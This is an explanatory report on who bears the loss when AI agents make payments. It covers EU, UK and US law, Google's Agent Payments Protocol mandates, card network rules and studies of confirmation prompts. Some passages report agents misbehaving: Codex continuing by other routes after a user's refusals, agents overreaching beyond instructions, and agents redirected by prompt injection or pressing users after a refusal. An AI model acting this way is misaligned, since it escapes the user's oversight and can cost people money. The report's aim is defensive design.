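A telephone call to the supplier can answer questions that a name check cannot, since the supplier knows whether it has changed banks or hired a billing company. The consumer organisation Which? likewise advises people to guard against all kinds of scams by verifying the claim with the person or organisation concerned, using trusted contact details, and by distrusting pressure to act quickly. The case for calling is based on how the fraud works, not on a measured fall in losses.

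Calling a supplier to confirm its account number can fail in predictable ways. The person who answers may say "yes, that sounds right" without checking, so it is safer to ask her to read out the number than to read it to her. A dishonest employee could confirm his own account as the supplier's. A malicious payee will also confirm that the account is his, so a call gives no protection against him.

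Calling is less of a burden if the company does it when a supplier's bank details change rather than each time it pays. A supplier it pays every month then needs only one call, and later approvers can rely on the result as long as they can see that somebody made the call and that the account number hasn't changed since.

### When an agent makes the payment in the EU or the UK

Authentication rules assume a person who can supply a PIN, a phone or a face scan. Freshfields finds that no current EU or UK rule explicitly addresses authentication started by a non-human, and law firms disagree about how much this matters. Addleshaw Goddard considers strong customer authentication impossible when transactions happen autonomously without the customer. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes several ways to comply. The customer might authenticate once, when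 she sets up the agent, or the agent might carry a token that records her earlier authentication. She could also list certain merchants as trusted beneficiaries, which the rules exempt from further checks.

Dynamic linking fits awkwardly with authentication at setup, because a customer who authenticates in January cannot see the amount and payee of a purchase that the agent will choose in March. A token works more naturally if she has already chosen the shop and the price, but then the agent has little left to decide. Solicitors Journal says that such arrangements must satisfy the rules "in substance as well as form", but nobody seems sure yet what that requires. Signed mandates, the next stage of this effort, are meant to record the customer's instructions precisely enough to settle the question.

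The payment provider bears most of the risk when consent is uncertain. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a UK provider must refund an unauthorised transaction unless it proves gross negligence or deliberate deception by the customer. If an agent overspends and the provider cannot show that the customer consented, the provider may have to pay. A firm that starts payments from customers' bank accounts on their behalf also remains responsible for what its systems do, however autonomously they run. Addleshaw Goddard expects consultations on a new UK payments regime, which could change some of these rules.

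A customer deceived into approving a payment did consent to it, so the refund for unauthorised payments does not cover her. Under a separate UK scheme, payment providers have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud since October 2024. The sending and receiving providers split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim, and a firm may deduct up to £100, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026). The scheme covers only payments to UK accounts by consumers, charities and the smallest businesses. Freshfields suggests that regulators might treat fraud through AI agents similarly, which could expose providers to large claims because agents can pay so quickly.

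The EU is moving towards a narrower right. On 29 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation. The European Parliament's economic affairs committee has since approved the package, and the full Parliament should vote around 14 December, according to The Paypers. The regulation would require payment providers to refund consumers deceived by a fraudster posing as their provider, if the consumers promptly told the provider and the police. The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) adds that a provider could refuse the refund if it proved that the consumer was grossly negligent. The right would not cover investment or romance scams, or the impersonation of a supplier, even if the victim were a consumer.

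The same regulation puts some of the loss on institutions that could have stopped the payment. If a receiving bank's failure to apply the name check caused a defective payment, the bank would have to compensate the payer's provider. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* summarises an earlier version of the text, which also linked refunds to whether providers had monitored transactions for fraud. If the Official Journal publishes the regulation between mid-January and the end of March 2027, the main refund rules will start to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Name checks would extend to all credit transfers about six months later.

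### When an agent makes the payment in the United States

American law makes it harder for a customer to argue that her agent went too far. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a summary by the law firm Goodwin, if a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make a payment, the law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even if the agent exceeded what she intended.

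Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, a payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, so it can be enough for the agent to look entitled to act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers payments by an agent that went beyond its instructions. The consumer can still dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss.

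Companies' payment orders, and all wire transfers, come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, even an unauthorised order generally binds the customer.

Under Article 4A, an order can bind a company even if nobody there assessed or authorised it. Suppose the company with the €48,200 invoice is American and its agent has the credentials to send wires. The agent reads the updated record and sends the order, and the bank runs the agreed procedure and finds nothing wrong. Because the bank followed the procedure, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the thief. If an approver had clicked without looking, the log would show an approval, but the company would still bear the loss.

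Goodwin calls this allocation of risk between banks and customers "sufficiently clear", but finds the allocation between customers and the companies that supply the agents much less clear. In one of its examples, an agent books a connecting flight that satisfies every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller had not said that she needed enough time to make the connection. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. It tells providers that a checkbox is not enough, and that their records should show both what the consumer reviewed and what she authorised.

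### Should a payment bind a customer who never judged it?

There are good reasons not to make a payment's validity depend on whether the approver thought about it. A bank can verify a code but not whether the approver considered the invoice. If inattention invalidated payments, a supplier that had shipped €48,200 of goods could lose the money because a clerk was distracted, and a buyer that regretted a purchase would have an incentive to claim that its clerk had not been paying attention. The Citibank litigation, in which the courts had to consider what the lenders should have noticed, gives some idea of how burdensome such questions can be to litigate.

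With a firm rule, people also know in advance who will bear a loss. A company that knows it will pay for its own mistakes can insure against them or phone its suppliers to confirm new bank details. Unlike the bank, it has the suppliers' old details, so it can often catch a changed account at the lowest cost.

However, the bank that opened the thief's account may have seen money arrive and leave within minutes, which the paying company could not see. A rule that puts the whole loss on the customer gives that bank little reason to act. The argument from care is weaker still for consumers who use agents, because the agent's supplier decides what they see before they agree. Regulation E presumes they consented to a payment they may have had no chance to assess.

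The British scheme suggests that finality and fairness conflict less than they seem to. The payment remains authorised, an honest recipient can keep the money, and the providers compensate the victim separately. Splitting the compensation equally between the providers, up to a cap, is about as clear a rule as making the customer bear the whole loss. UK Finance reports that providers reimbursed 88% of eligible losses in the first year.

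It is less certain whether the scheme also reduces fraud. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that an independent review published by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator found lower losses and a net benefit in the first year. UK Finance, whose members pay the claims, objects that reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud", and its own fraud totals rose. Both could be right, because UK Finance's totals include larger businesses and payments abroad, which the scheme doesn't cover, and scams that began years before anyone reported them. Settling the matter would require an estimate of losses without the scheme, which the yearly totals don't provide.

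Excluding larger businesses is easier to defend, since a finance department can reasonably phone a supplier before sending €48,200 to a new account. But the exclusion also applies to a firm of fifteen people whose only bookkeeper works two days a week. If she approves the thief's invoice, even after reading it carefully, the firm has no right to reimbursement under the scheme.

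## Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Bank authentication links a payment to a person, an amount and a payee, but it doesn't record what the customer asked her agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a system of such mandates, on 16 September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which will develop it further.

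The protocol's documentation treats every language model as a potential attacker and assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in an email redirects an agent. So although the agent may search, choose and draft, conventional software compares the resulting purchase with terms that the user signed.

### From three mandates to two

The first version of AP2 had three mandates. A cart mandate recorded the basket that a user approved in person. An intent mandate recorded what she wanted the agent to buy in her absence. A payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

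AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the later specification, has two types of mandate. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either can be open, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find, or closed, applying to one particular basket. The old cart mandate corresponds roughly to a closed checkout mandate, and the old intent mandate to an open one.

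In AP2's first version, the intent mandate contained the agent's description of the user's goal in ordinary language, and the merchant decided whether it could fulfil the request, as AP2's *Life of a Transaction* explains. An open mandate instead lists constraints that software can evaluate, such as a maximum amount or a set of product codes, and a constraint that the software doesn't recognise counts as failed. This makes the checks much stricter, but the standard constraints can't express some wishes. In an example from the first version, a user wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Software can enforce the price limit, but no standard constraint covers closeness to the stage. Developers may define new constraints if they also supply a method for evaluating them.

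### A purchase with the user present

Suppose a user asks her agent for a pair of red shoes. The agent finds a shop and fills a basket. The merchant signs the basket, committing to supply these goods at this price. If the agent later changed the price or the product, the merchant's signature would no longer match the basket.

The agent then selects a card held by the user's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and drafts the two mandates. It cannot sign them for her and must pass them to a "trusted surface", a screen in a wallet, browser or phone that runs on conventional code and may not delegate any of its work to a language model. The screen shows the user the basket and the payment. She confirms with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed basket, a short code that changes if anything in the basket changes, so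 nobody can reuse her approval for other goods. The signature resembles dynamic linking but covers the goods as well as the amount and the payee.

The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current basket and asks its payment processor to take the money. The processor checks that the token belongs to this basket. The processor then signs a receipt for the payment, and the merchant signs one for the order.

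The trusted surface is meant to stop an agent from showing the user one basket and getting her signature on another. It may not be independent of the agent's supplier, because the specification lets one company fill several or all of the roles. The agent also writes the content that the screen displays. In one illustrative request, for a $150 rabbit, the agent submits the wording of the confirmation screen and the binding mandates as separate items. To prevent a mismatch, the trusted surface would have to check that the two agree or generate the screen from the mandates.

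Even a perfect trusted surface shows the user only the basket that the agent chose. The price comes from the merchant, who signs it, and this helps protect the user from a price that the agent garbled or invented. But the agent also chose the merchant, so the signed price is not independent evidence that these shoes were a sensible choice.

### A purchase with the user absent

Suppose a user wants a ticket to a sold-out concert. Two authorised sellers occasionally release returned tickets. She will pay at most €120, would accept standing room or a seat in the upper tier, and wants the agent to stop trying if it hasn't bought a ticket by Friday evening.

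The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants and drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists the sellers and the codes of the acceptable tickets, and the payment mandate sets the cap, the payees and the card. She reviews the mandates on the trusted surface, authenticates and leaves. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.

On Wednesday one of the sellers offers an upper-tier seat for €114 and signs the basket. The agent signs closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the payment, the seller checks the ticket, and the purchase goes through without the user having seen the seat.

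| Term | What the user fixed | What the agent chose | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | One, standing or upper tier | Upper tier | The seller |
| Seller | Either of two | One of them | The seller and the credential provider |
| Price | At most €120 | €114 | The credential provider and the card network |
| Card | One named card | Nothing | The credential provider and the card network |
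| Date of purchase | By Friday evening | Wednesday | Anyone who verifies the mandates |
| Position of the seat | Nothing | Row and number | Nobody, for lack of a condition |
| Search for cheaper tickets | Nothing | When to stop looking | Nobody |

The seller checks whether the ticket is one the user wanted, and it earns money if it finds that it is. A dishonest seller would leave signed evidence against itself, which deters cheating somewhat. When a request is too vague, the seller can return an error and have the user approve the final basket herself. The first version's documentation gives the example of a seller with three kinds of seats that fit the request. The seller may ask the user to pick one or sell her the cheapest, and the documentation acknowledges that sellers will weigh lost sales against returns when they decide.

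The later version does hide the user's budget from some sellers. A merchant could learn from an intent mandate that she was willing to pay €120, which gave it little reason to offer her a ticket for €95. The cap is now in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the network and the payment processor. A seller that processes its own payments may still see the cap.

The limit of one ticket isn't fully secure. If both sellers release a ticket at the same moment, a manipulated agent might try to buy both with the same open mandate. The specification forbids the agent from presenting the mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the earlier attempt failed. But the agent's own supplier has to enforce this, for instance with conventional code that guards the signing key. Credential providers and networks are allowed, but not required, to reject the duplicate.

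A cap can also be written in the wrong unit. The protocol's schema gives amounts in cents, so €120 becomes 12000, yet one example in the documentation sets a maximum of 100.50. A program that confused cents with euros could raise the user's limit a hundredfold, so the trusted surface should show her the sum that the credential provider will enforce.

### What the signature establishes

Valid signatures on the mandates and receipts show that whoever controlled the signing key approved the terms, that the merchant offered the basket, and that nobody altered either afterwards. This would settle many ordinary disputes, such as when a buyer denies having ordered anything or a merchant changes the price.

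AP2 goes slightly further and calls the records evidence of what the user "saw", but they are only evidence of what the screen should have displayed. The user may have been distracted when she signed, and the signature doesn't show whether she compared the shoes with others or noticed that they were the wrong colour. It proves formal approval about as well as any record could, but gives almost no evidence of whether the approval was substantive.

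It also matters whose key signs the mandate. In one arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a credential that an outside issuer gave to the user. In the other, the company that supplies the agent gets the user's consent and then signs with its own key, so the mandate amounts to the company's assurance that the user agreed. Merchants may be happy to rely on that assurance, but in a dispute between the user and the company, the record comes from the company itself.

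Suppose the user asks for red shoes, the agent puts blue ones in the basket, and the user signs. The first version of AP2 discusses this case under the heading "Mispick, Approved by User" and names the signed cart mandate, which shows the blue shoes, as the key evidence. It does not state who pays, and it calls its list of cases a non-binding guide because each payment network writes its own liability rules. But the evidence clearly supports the merchant's case, and the user would have to rely on the merchant's return policy. If the agent had instead bought the shoes in her absence and broken a condition she had signed, the same kind of evidence would support her case.

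The accompanying principles place accountability on the user, the merchant or the card's issuer in the vast majority of cases. They place it on the AI agent only if a "load bearing" decision of the agent's is wrong, such as when a fraudster takes over the agent. They don't mention the agent's developer. Elsewhere, the document describes the user's confirmation as the "load bearing step where the user verifies everything". So if she signs for the blue shoes, the designers would probably treat the mistake as hers.

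There is a case for that, since someone who orders the wrong colour from an ordinary website also has to send the shoes back, and a merchant that shipped exactly what the signed basket contained has done nothing wrong. But the agent's user, unlike the website's customer, paid to have the shoes chosen for her. The agent's supplier is in the best position to make such mistakes rarer, yet it bears no cost under this approach unless a contract or a court imposes one. The later version omits the list of cases, describes only the evidence, and leaves dispute resolution outside its scope.

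### Can limits set in advance replace approvals?

A person who approves forty purchases a month may give each one a few seconds, and less as approval fatigue sets in. If she instead spends ten minutes on one mandate, she can think about the spending cap, the sellers and the end date before any seller pressures her with a countdown timer. Software will then enforce her limits equally strictly on every purchase.

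A later deception also can't easily change limits that already exist. Suppose the company with the €48,200 invoice had signed a mandate in January that named the supplier's bank account. After the thief's email, the agent would still have drafted a payment to the new account, but the payment would have failed the check, however reassuring the agent's summary was. (The protocol's standard entry for a payee has an identifier, a name and an optional website, so the company would have to use the account number as the identifier or add a constraint for it.)

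A payment would also fail the check if the supplier really had changed banks, and somebody would then have to sign a new mandate. That would be the thief's best chance, because the agent would draft the new mandate from the altered record. The company would still be better off, because signing a new mandate would be a rare and obvious occasion to phone the supplier, whereas before, the new account number was easy to miss among hundreds of payments.

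Limits also cap losses. According to AP2, they keep the worst effects of a manipulated agent "strictly bounded", but the maximum loss depends on which limits the user sets. If she signs a mandate for one payment of up to €120 a month, at most twelve times, she could lose up to €1,440. Adding a total budget of €500 reduces that to €500. The protocol also permits payments on demand with no maximum number, in which case, without a budget, the €120 would limit each payment but not the total. Ten mandates for €120 each, none of which looks large alone, together put €1,200 at risk.

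The main objection is that a user can set limits only on things she thinks of. The agent in Goodwin's example followed every instruction and still booked an impractical one-hour connection. The concert ticket could be for a seat behind a pillar, or admit only its original buyer, and still pass every check. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, disputes over purchases like these are unavoidable because "no party can specify all contingencies in the world", and an agent may fill the gaps in ways no sensible person would.

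*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons written with help from AI tools, calls these purchases "misauthorized" because the agent followed its configured rules but did not do what the consumer expected. The firm expects them to become one of the most important areas of dispute. The protocol's original list of cases does not cover them, since the user neither approved the final basket nor set a condition that the agent broke.

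One reply is to write a narrower mandate. This works for a replacement water filter with a known product code, but poorly for a holiday, because a user who lists every acceptable flight and hotel has already done most of the agent's work.

Another option is to have the agent stop and ask in doubtful cases. The alert on Mondaq recommends a confirmation step for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment methods. That would catch some fraud, but it could miss the one-hour connection, which a well-known airline might sell at a normal price. The seller of the concert ticket may well know about the pillar but has a reason not to mention it.

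Making purchases reversible seems more promising, because it helps even with problems that nobody anticipated. The intent mandate could include refundability as a condition. The standard constraints in the later version don't include it, although the documentation's sample basket states a 30-day return policy. Adding a constraint that checks for refundability looks fairly easy, at least for sellers that state their policies in a standard form. It would not help with concert tickets, which sellers often refuse to take back.

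The best reply is probably that hurried approvals would miss many of the same problems. Someone who looks at a ticket for three seconds won't discover the pillar either. But even a quick look before a purchase might well show her that the shoes are blue or that the flight leaves at five in the morning. People often recognise what they don't want only when they see it, and with an open mandate the user sees nothing until after the purchase.

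Limits set in advance give a user better control than a stream of quick confirmations when she can describe what she wants by product, payee or price, and can afford the worst purchase her limits allow. A €120 concert ticket probably meets both conditions. For a €5,000 holiday, she should set limits and also check the final basket.

This assumes that she thought about the limits. The agent also drafts the open mandate, based on its own understanding of the request. If she said "around a hundred euros" and the agent wrote €120, she may sign that figure with as little thought as she would have given to signing a basket. Her approval of every purchase under the mandate would then be only a formality. A simple precaution would be to have her type the cap herself.

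Expiry and revocation are meant to let the user correct a bad mandate. The specification recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task, and the mandates in the sneaker example expire after an hour. It provides less support for revocation. The agent should offer a way to manage active mandates, but the checks listed for merchants and credential providers do not mention whether the user has revoked the mandate. If the agent's software fails to pass on a revocation, a seller could accept the old mandate in good faith until it expires.

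### Card network rules on recording the delegation

The protocol leaves disputes to the payment networks, so the networks' rules matter more to a user than the protocol's list of cases. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for payments by agents to 18 April 2026. According to FBT Gibbons, Visa's main rulebook now expressly covers these payments and requires identity verification and a payment token provided by Visa's system.

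According to the alert on Mondaq, Visa expects companies that let users order through agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match the scope of what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. In practice, a company would need something like a mandate to do this, whether or not it uses Google's protocol.

FBT Gibbons finds that Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents, and that its requirements for them appear in product programmes such as Agent Pay. In March 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, which AlgeriaTech describes as an open-source framework for tamper-resistant records of what a user authorised.

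Purchases by agents fit poorly into the older card rules. Those rules distinguish payments that the cardholder makes herself from payments that a merchant takes later, such as a subscription renewal. The later payment must refer back to an original one that the cardholder authenticated. The concert-goer was absent when the agent bought her ticket, and she may never have dealt with that seller before, so there may be no original payment to refer to. FBT Gibbons knows of no network rule that creates a separate class for purchases by agents.

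Visa claims that its passkeys link each agent's payment to a verified user and her explicit instruction, and so keep her "fully in control of when and how payments are made". The link is valuable, but it doesn't give her full control. The concert-goer's explicit instruction was to buy a ticket by Friday for no more than €120, which left the agent to choose the day, the price and the seat.

Good records will still make it easier to decide whether an agent broke its limits, but they help much less when the agent kept to them and bought something useless. A newsletter from TinyFish reports that Visa holds cardholders responsible for what their agents do, and that an agent misreading its instructions is not one of the standard reasons for disputing a card payment. The user could still make a claim against the company that supplied the agent, because following the network's rules does not protect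 that company from its own customers, according to the alert on Mondaq.

All of this depends on the agent paying by card. Google's protocol also works with x402, a system for paying in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons points out that x402 payments settle instantly and give the buyer no right to a chargeback. If a mandate allows both a card and stablecoins, whether the user can dispute the purchase depends on which one the agent chooses.

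## Confirmation prompts in AI agents

With a confirmation prompt, the agent pauses during a task, states what it is about to do, and waits for the user to approve or refuse. Unlike a mandate, which sets the terms before the agent starts work, a prompt lets the user object to things she didn't think to rule out in advance. This works only if the agent asks at the right moments and the user reads what it asks. Developers have published rules about when to ask. Some evidence on how people answer appeared in 2026, though nearly all of it comes from programmers.

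### When an agent has to ask

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains that the company graded the actions of Operator, an early agent that worked in a web browser, by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. OpenAI then required safeguards, such as explicit confirmation, for actions including financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events. For example, buying the wrong pair of shoes would only inconvenience and frustrate the user, but OpenAI thought that was reason enough for a safeguard before the agent completed the purchase.

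OpenAI's general rules leave more to the model's judgement. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask clarifying questions as appropriate, limit side effects and express uncertainty. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Under these rules, the agent with the €48,200 invoice would ask about the bank account only if it recognised that the new number might be wrong, so it would have no reason to ask if it trusted the supplier's record.

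Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for confirmation by default before it ran commands or changed files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would decide instead from 14 August, in new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. An update on 22 October extended this to most Claude apps on those plans. The check blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

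Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the criteria behind this check. More than twenty default rules block actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside the company, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. None of the post's rule groups concerns purchases or transfers. The check might still stop a payment for being irreversible, but a company that lets Claude pay its bills would be unwise to rely on that.

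Under one of Anthropic's principles, whatever an agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the check should block the deletion, because the user never named that job. This principle would suit payments well. For example, "pay the supplier" wouldn't authorise a payment to an account number that the agent found in an email.

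The system that holds the money can require confirmation even when the agent doesn't. For instance, changing a setting in Claude should not remove Mercury's own approval step for ordinary payments.

OpenAI has also begun to measure whether its agents ask for confirmation when they should. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of user confirmations during computer use, and OpenAI has the same evaluation for GPT-5.6. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tested for the opposite fault, "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it had reported as a deceptive behaviour in an earlier model. Both tests are necessary because an agent that asked before every step would never miss a required confirmation but would be very frustrating to use.

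Anthropic's closest equivalent is the miss rate of its automated check. Anthropic collected 52 real actions in which Claude had taken more initiative than its user wanted, and the check let through 17% of them, or about nine. The sample is small enough that a few different cases would change the rate noticeably. Neither company's measure covers how the user responds to a confirmation prompt.

### What a request should tell the approver

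A confirmation prompt can state exactly what an agent will do and still omit what the user needs to know to decide whether to approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks to run "python3 setup.py". The command is routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt doesn't show. Similarly, the prompt "Send €48,200 to this account" leaves out important information if the company has never paid that account before.

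A better request for the invoice might read:

> Pay €48,200 to the supplier's account ending 7731? The company has never paid this account. A clerk entered it last week after an email, and there is no record of a call to confirm it. The previous 31 payments went to an account ending 2046. The bank may be unable to recover the money after release.

An approver can read this prompt in about twenty seconds. It states the exact action, its main consequence, the evidence against approving it and what nobody has yet verified. It leaves out the matching purchase order, which would only reassure her.

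The agent can report evidence against a payment only if it looks for some, so its instructions should require it to search for reasons not to pay. Requests can also be worded to mislead approvers, which is another reason for the payment software itself to supply the account history.

A confirmation request would be worse if it included everything the agent knows. In the survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. AWS advises developers to highlight the key factors in the decision and keep the full record where reviewers can open it.

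The request also has to arrive in time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint appearing after the payment "records consent too late". They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 40 clearly described how the agent gets access to its tools, but only 6 clearly described where a person could step in. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and undisclosed controls may exist, so these figures are better evidence of what developers publish than of what they build. AWS recommends a safe default, typically blocking the action, when nobody answers a request in time. For a supplier's invoice, this might mean a late fee, which is small compared with losing €48,200.

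An agent may carry on by another route after an approver refuses a request. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after he refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it stopped asking but kept working. He could not tell whether its new approach complied with his refusals. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer path after a block and not to get around it, but it isn't always obvious whether an alternative is a safer path or a way around the block.

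If the approver refuses the transfer to the new account, the agent may find that the supplier's website takes cards and ask to pay that way. This may be a good solution if she distrusted only the account number. But if she doubted that the email or the invoice was genuine, the agent is pressing her to approve a payment she has just refused. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. A payment screen could offer a choice between "not to this account" and "nothing to this supplier until I have phoned".

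### What people do with repeated requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Just under half of the 107 said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that he "stopped caring". Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of an agent being faster.

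About three-quarters of the same people said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is encouraging for payments, where an unfamiliar account should seem unexpected, but only if the screen shows that the account is unfamiliar.

The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overestimate how carefully they read. They were also programmers, who can often test an agent's work in an isolated environment or restore an earlier version, so approving without reading may be a reasonable risk for them. Someone who approves payments can rarely undo a mistake so easily and may have to explain it to an auditor. That might make them more careful, but the study can't show whether it does.

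Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that damaged or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically, in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, and some involved both. The model was a cause in 168 reports, and the software that runs its commands was a cause in 218.

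The most common failure of review in these reports was that no review took place. The study also attributes this to the prompts, because users switched them off to avoid answering hundreds per session. That explanation is plausible, but the reports can't show how often it happens. People post when an agent wipes a drive but not when a prompt stops one from doing so, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. The study therefore gives no failure rate for coding, let alone for payments.

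Anthropic has usage data on Claude Code's permission prompts that public reports lack. Users approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether.

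As with Ramp's recommendations, a high approval rate may simply mean that most requests were fine. By comparison, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Users may have better reasons to reject plans, since a plan can be harmless and still not be what they want. But the figure suggests that people engage with a request when it covers a meaningful piece of work. For payments, the equivalent might be one well-organised review of the week's payment run, with the changed accounts at the top.

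To test whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

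Anthropic also reports that the automated check missed 116 commands, of which people caught 6, about 5%. People caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or nearly 15%. They therefore did worse on the commands that the check missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

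There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to payments. The testers had no code of their own to lose and were presumably paid whether or not they caught anything, while a finance employee who approves a theft may get into trouble at work. But a programmer can recognise a command that deletes files more easily than an approver can recognise a stolen supplier account, because the account number looks like any other. Anthropic was also testing a feature that it wanted to make the default. It doesn't report whether the position of the dangerous command was random. If it wasn't, the testers who got past 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

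Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

Letting people write rules in advance doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. In an experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Participants who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", so they still had to make those decisions when prompted. People explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached.

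### A model of limited attention

If each request uses up some of the approver's attention, an extra request can do harm even when the payment in it is sound. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. The reviewer answers her first C requests perfectly, and each later request reduces her reliability by two percentage points until it reaches a floor of 20%. The chance that she stops a dangerous action in request number n is:

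r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity C of 25, she is fully reliable up to request 25, 70% reliable at request 40, and 20% reliable from request 65 onwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent prepares 100 payments a day, 4 of them faulty. Software ranks the payments by risk, sends the riskiest to one approver and releases the rest. The faulty payments are spread evenly through her queue.

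| Payments sent to the approver | Faulty payments among them | Average chance of stopping each | Faulty payments stopped | Faulty payments released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 3 | 94% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 56% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Reviewing 40 payments is the best of the three options. If the reviewer checks only 25, she makes no mistakes but never sees two of the faulty payments. She sees every faulty payment if she checks all 100, but fails to stop almost half of them because she is too tired.

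Turan finds the same pattern in 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, which he scored for risk with a language model. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent her 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when she was sent everything. Both failure rates are high because the set consists largely of hard cases and the risk scores were poor.

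The result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. Turan invented the fatigue curve to resemble a known phenomenon, and if reviewers tire quickly enough, the best amount of review will always be less than full review. He acknowledges this and calls for a study with real reviewers.

He also excludes banking fraud from the model's scope. He argues that in cases where the truth eventually comes out, one can measure the reviewer and the software against it and use whichever predicts better. That is a good reason to measure both, but the person approving payments will still be tired. The truth about the €48,200 may also take weeks to emerge, and the company has to decide today who should review the payment.

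A larger problem is the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, the approver who receives 40 payments, 3 of them faulty, would stop about 0.5 of the faulty ones rather than 2.8. Fatigue made the testers worse, but most missed the command before they had much time to tire. If payment approvers behave similarly, sending fewer requests will help only a little unless each request also gives them a reason to stop.

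### Asking only about the risky payments

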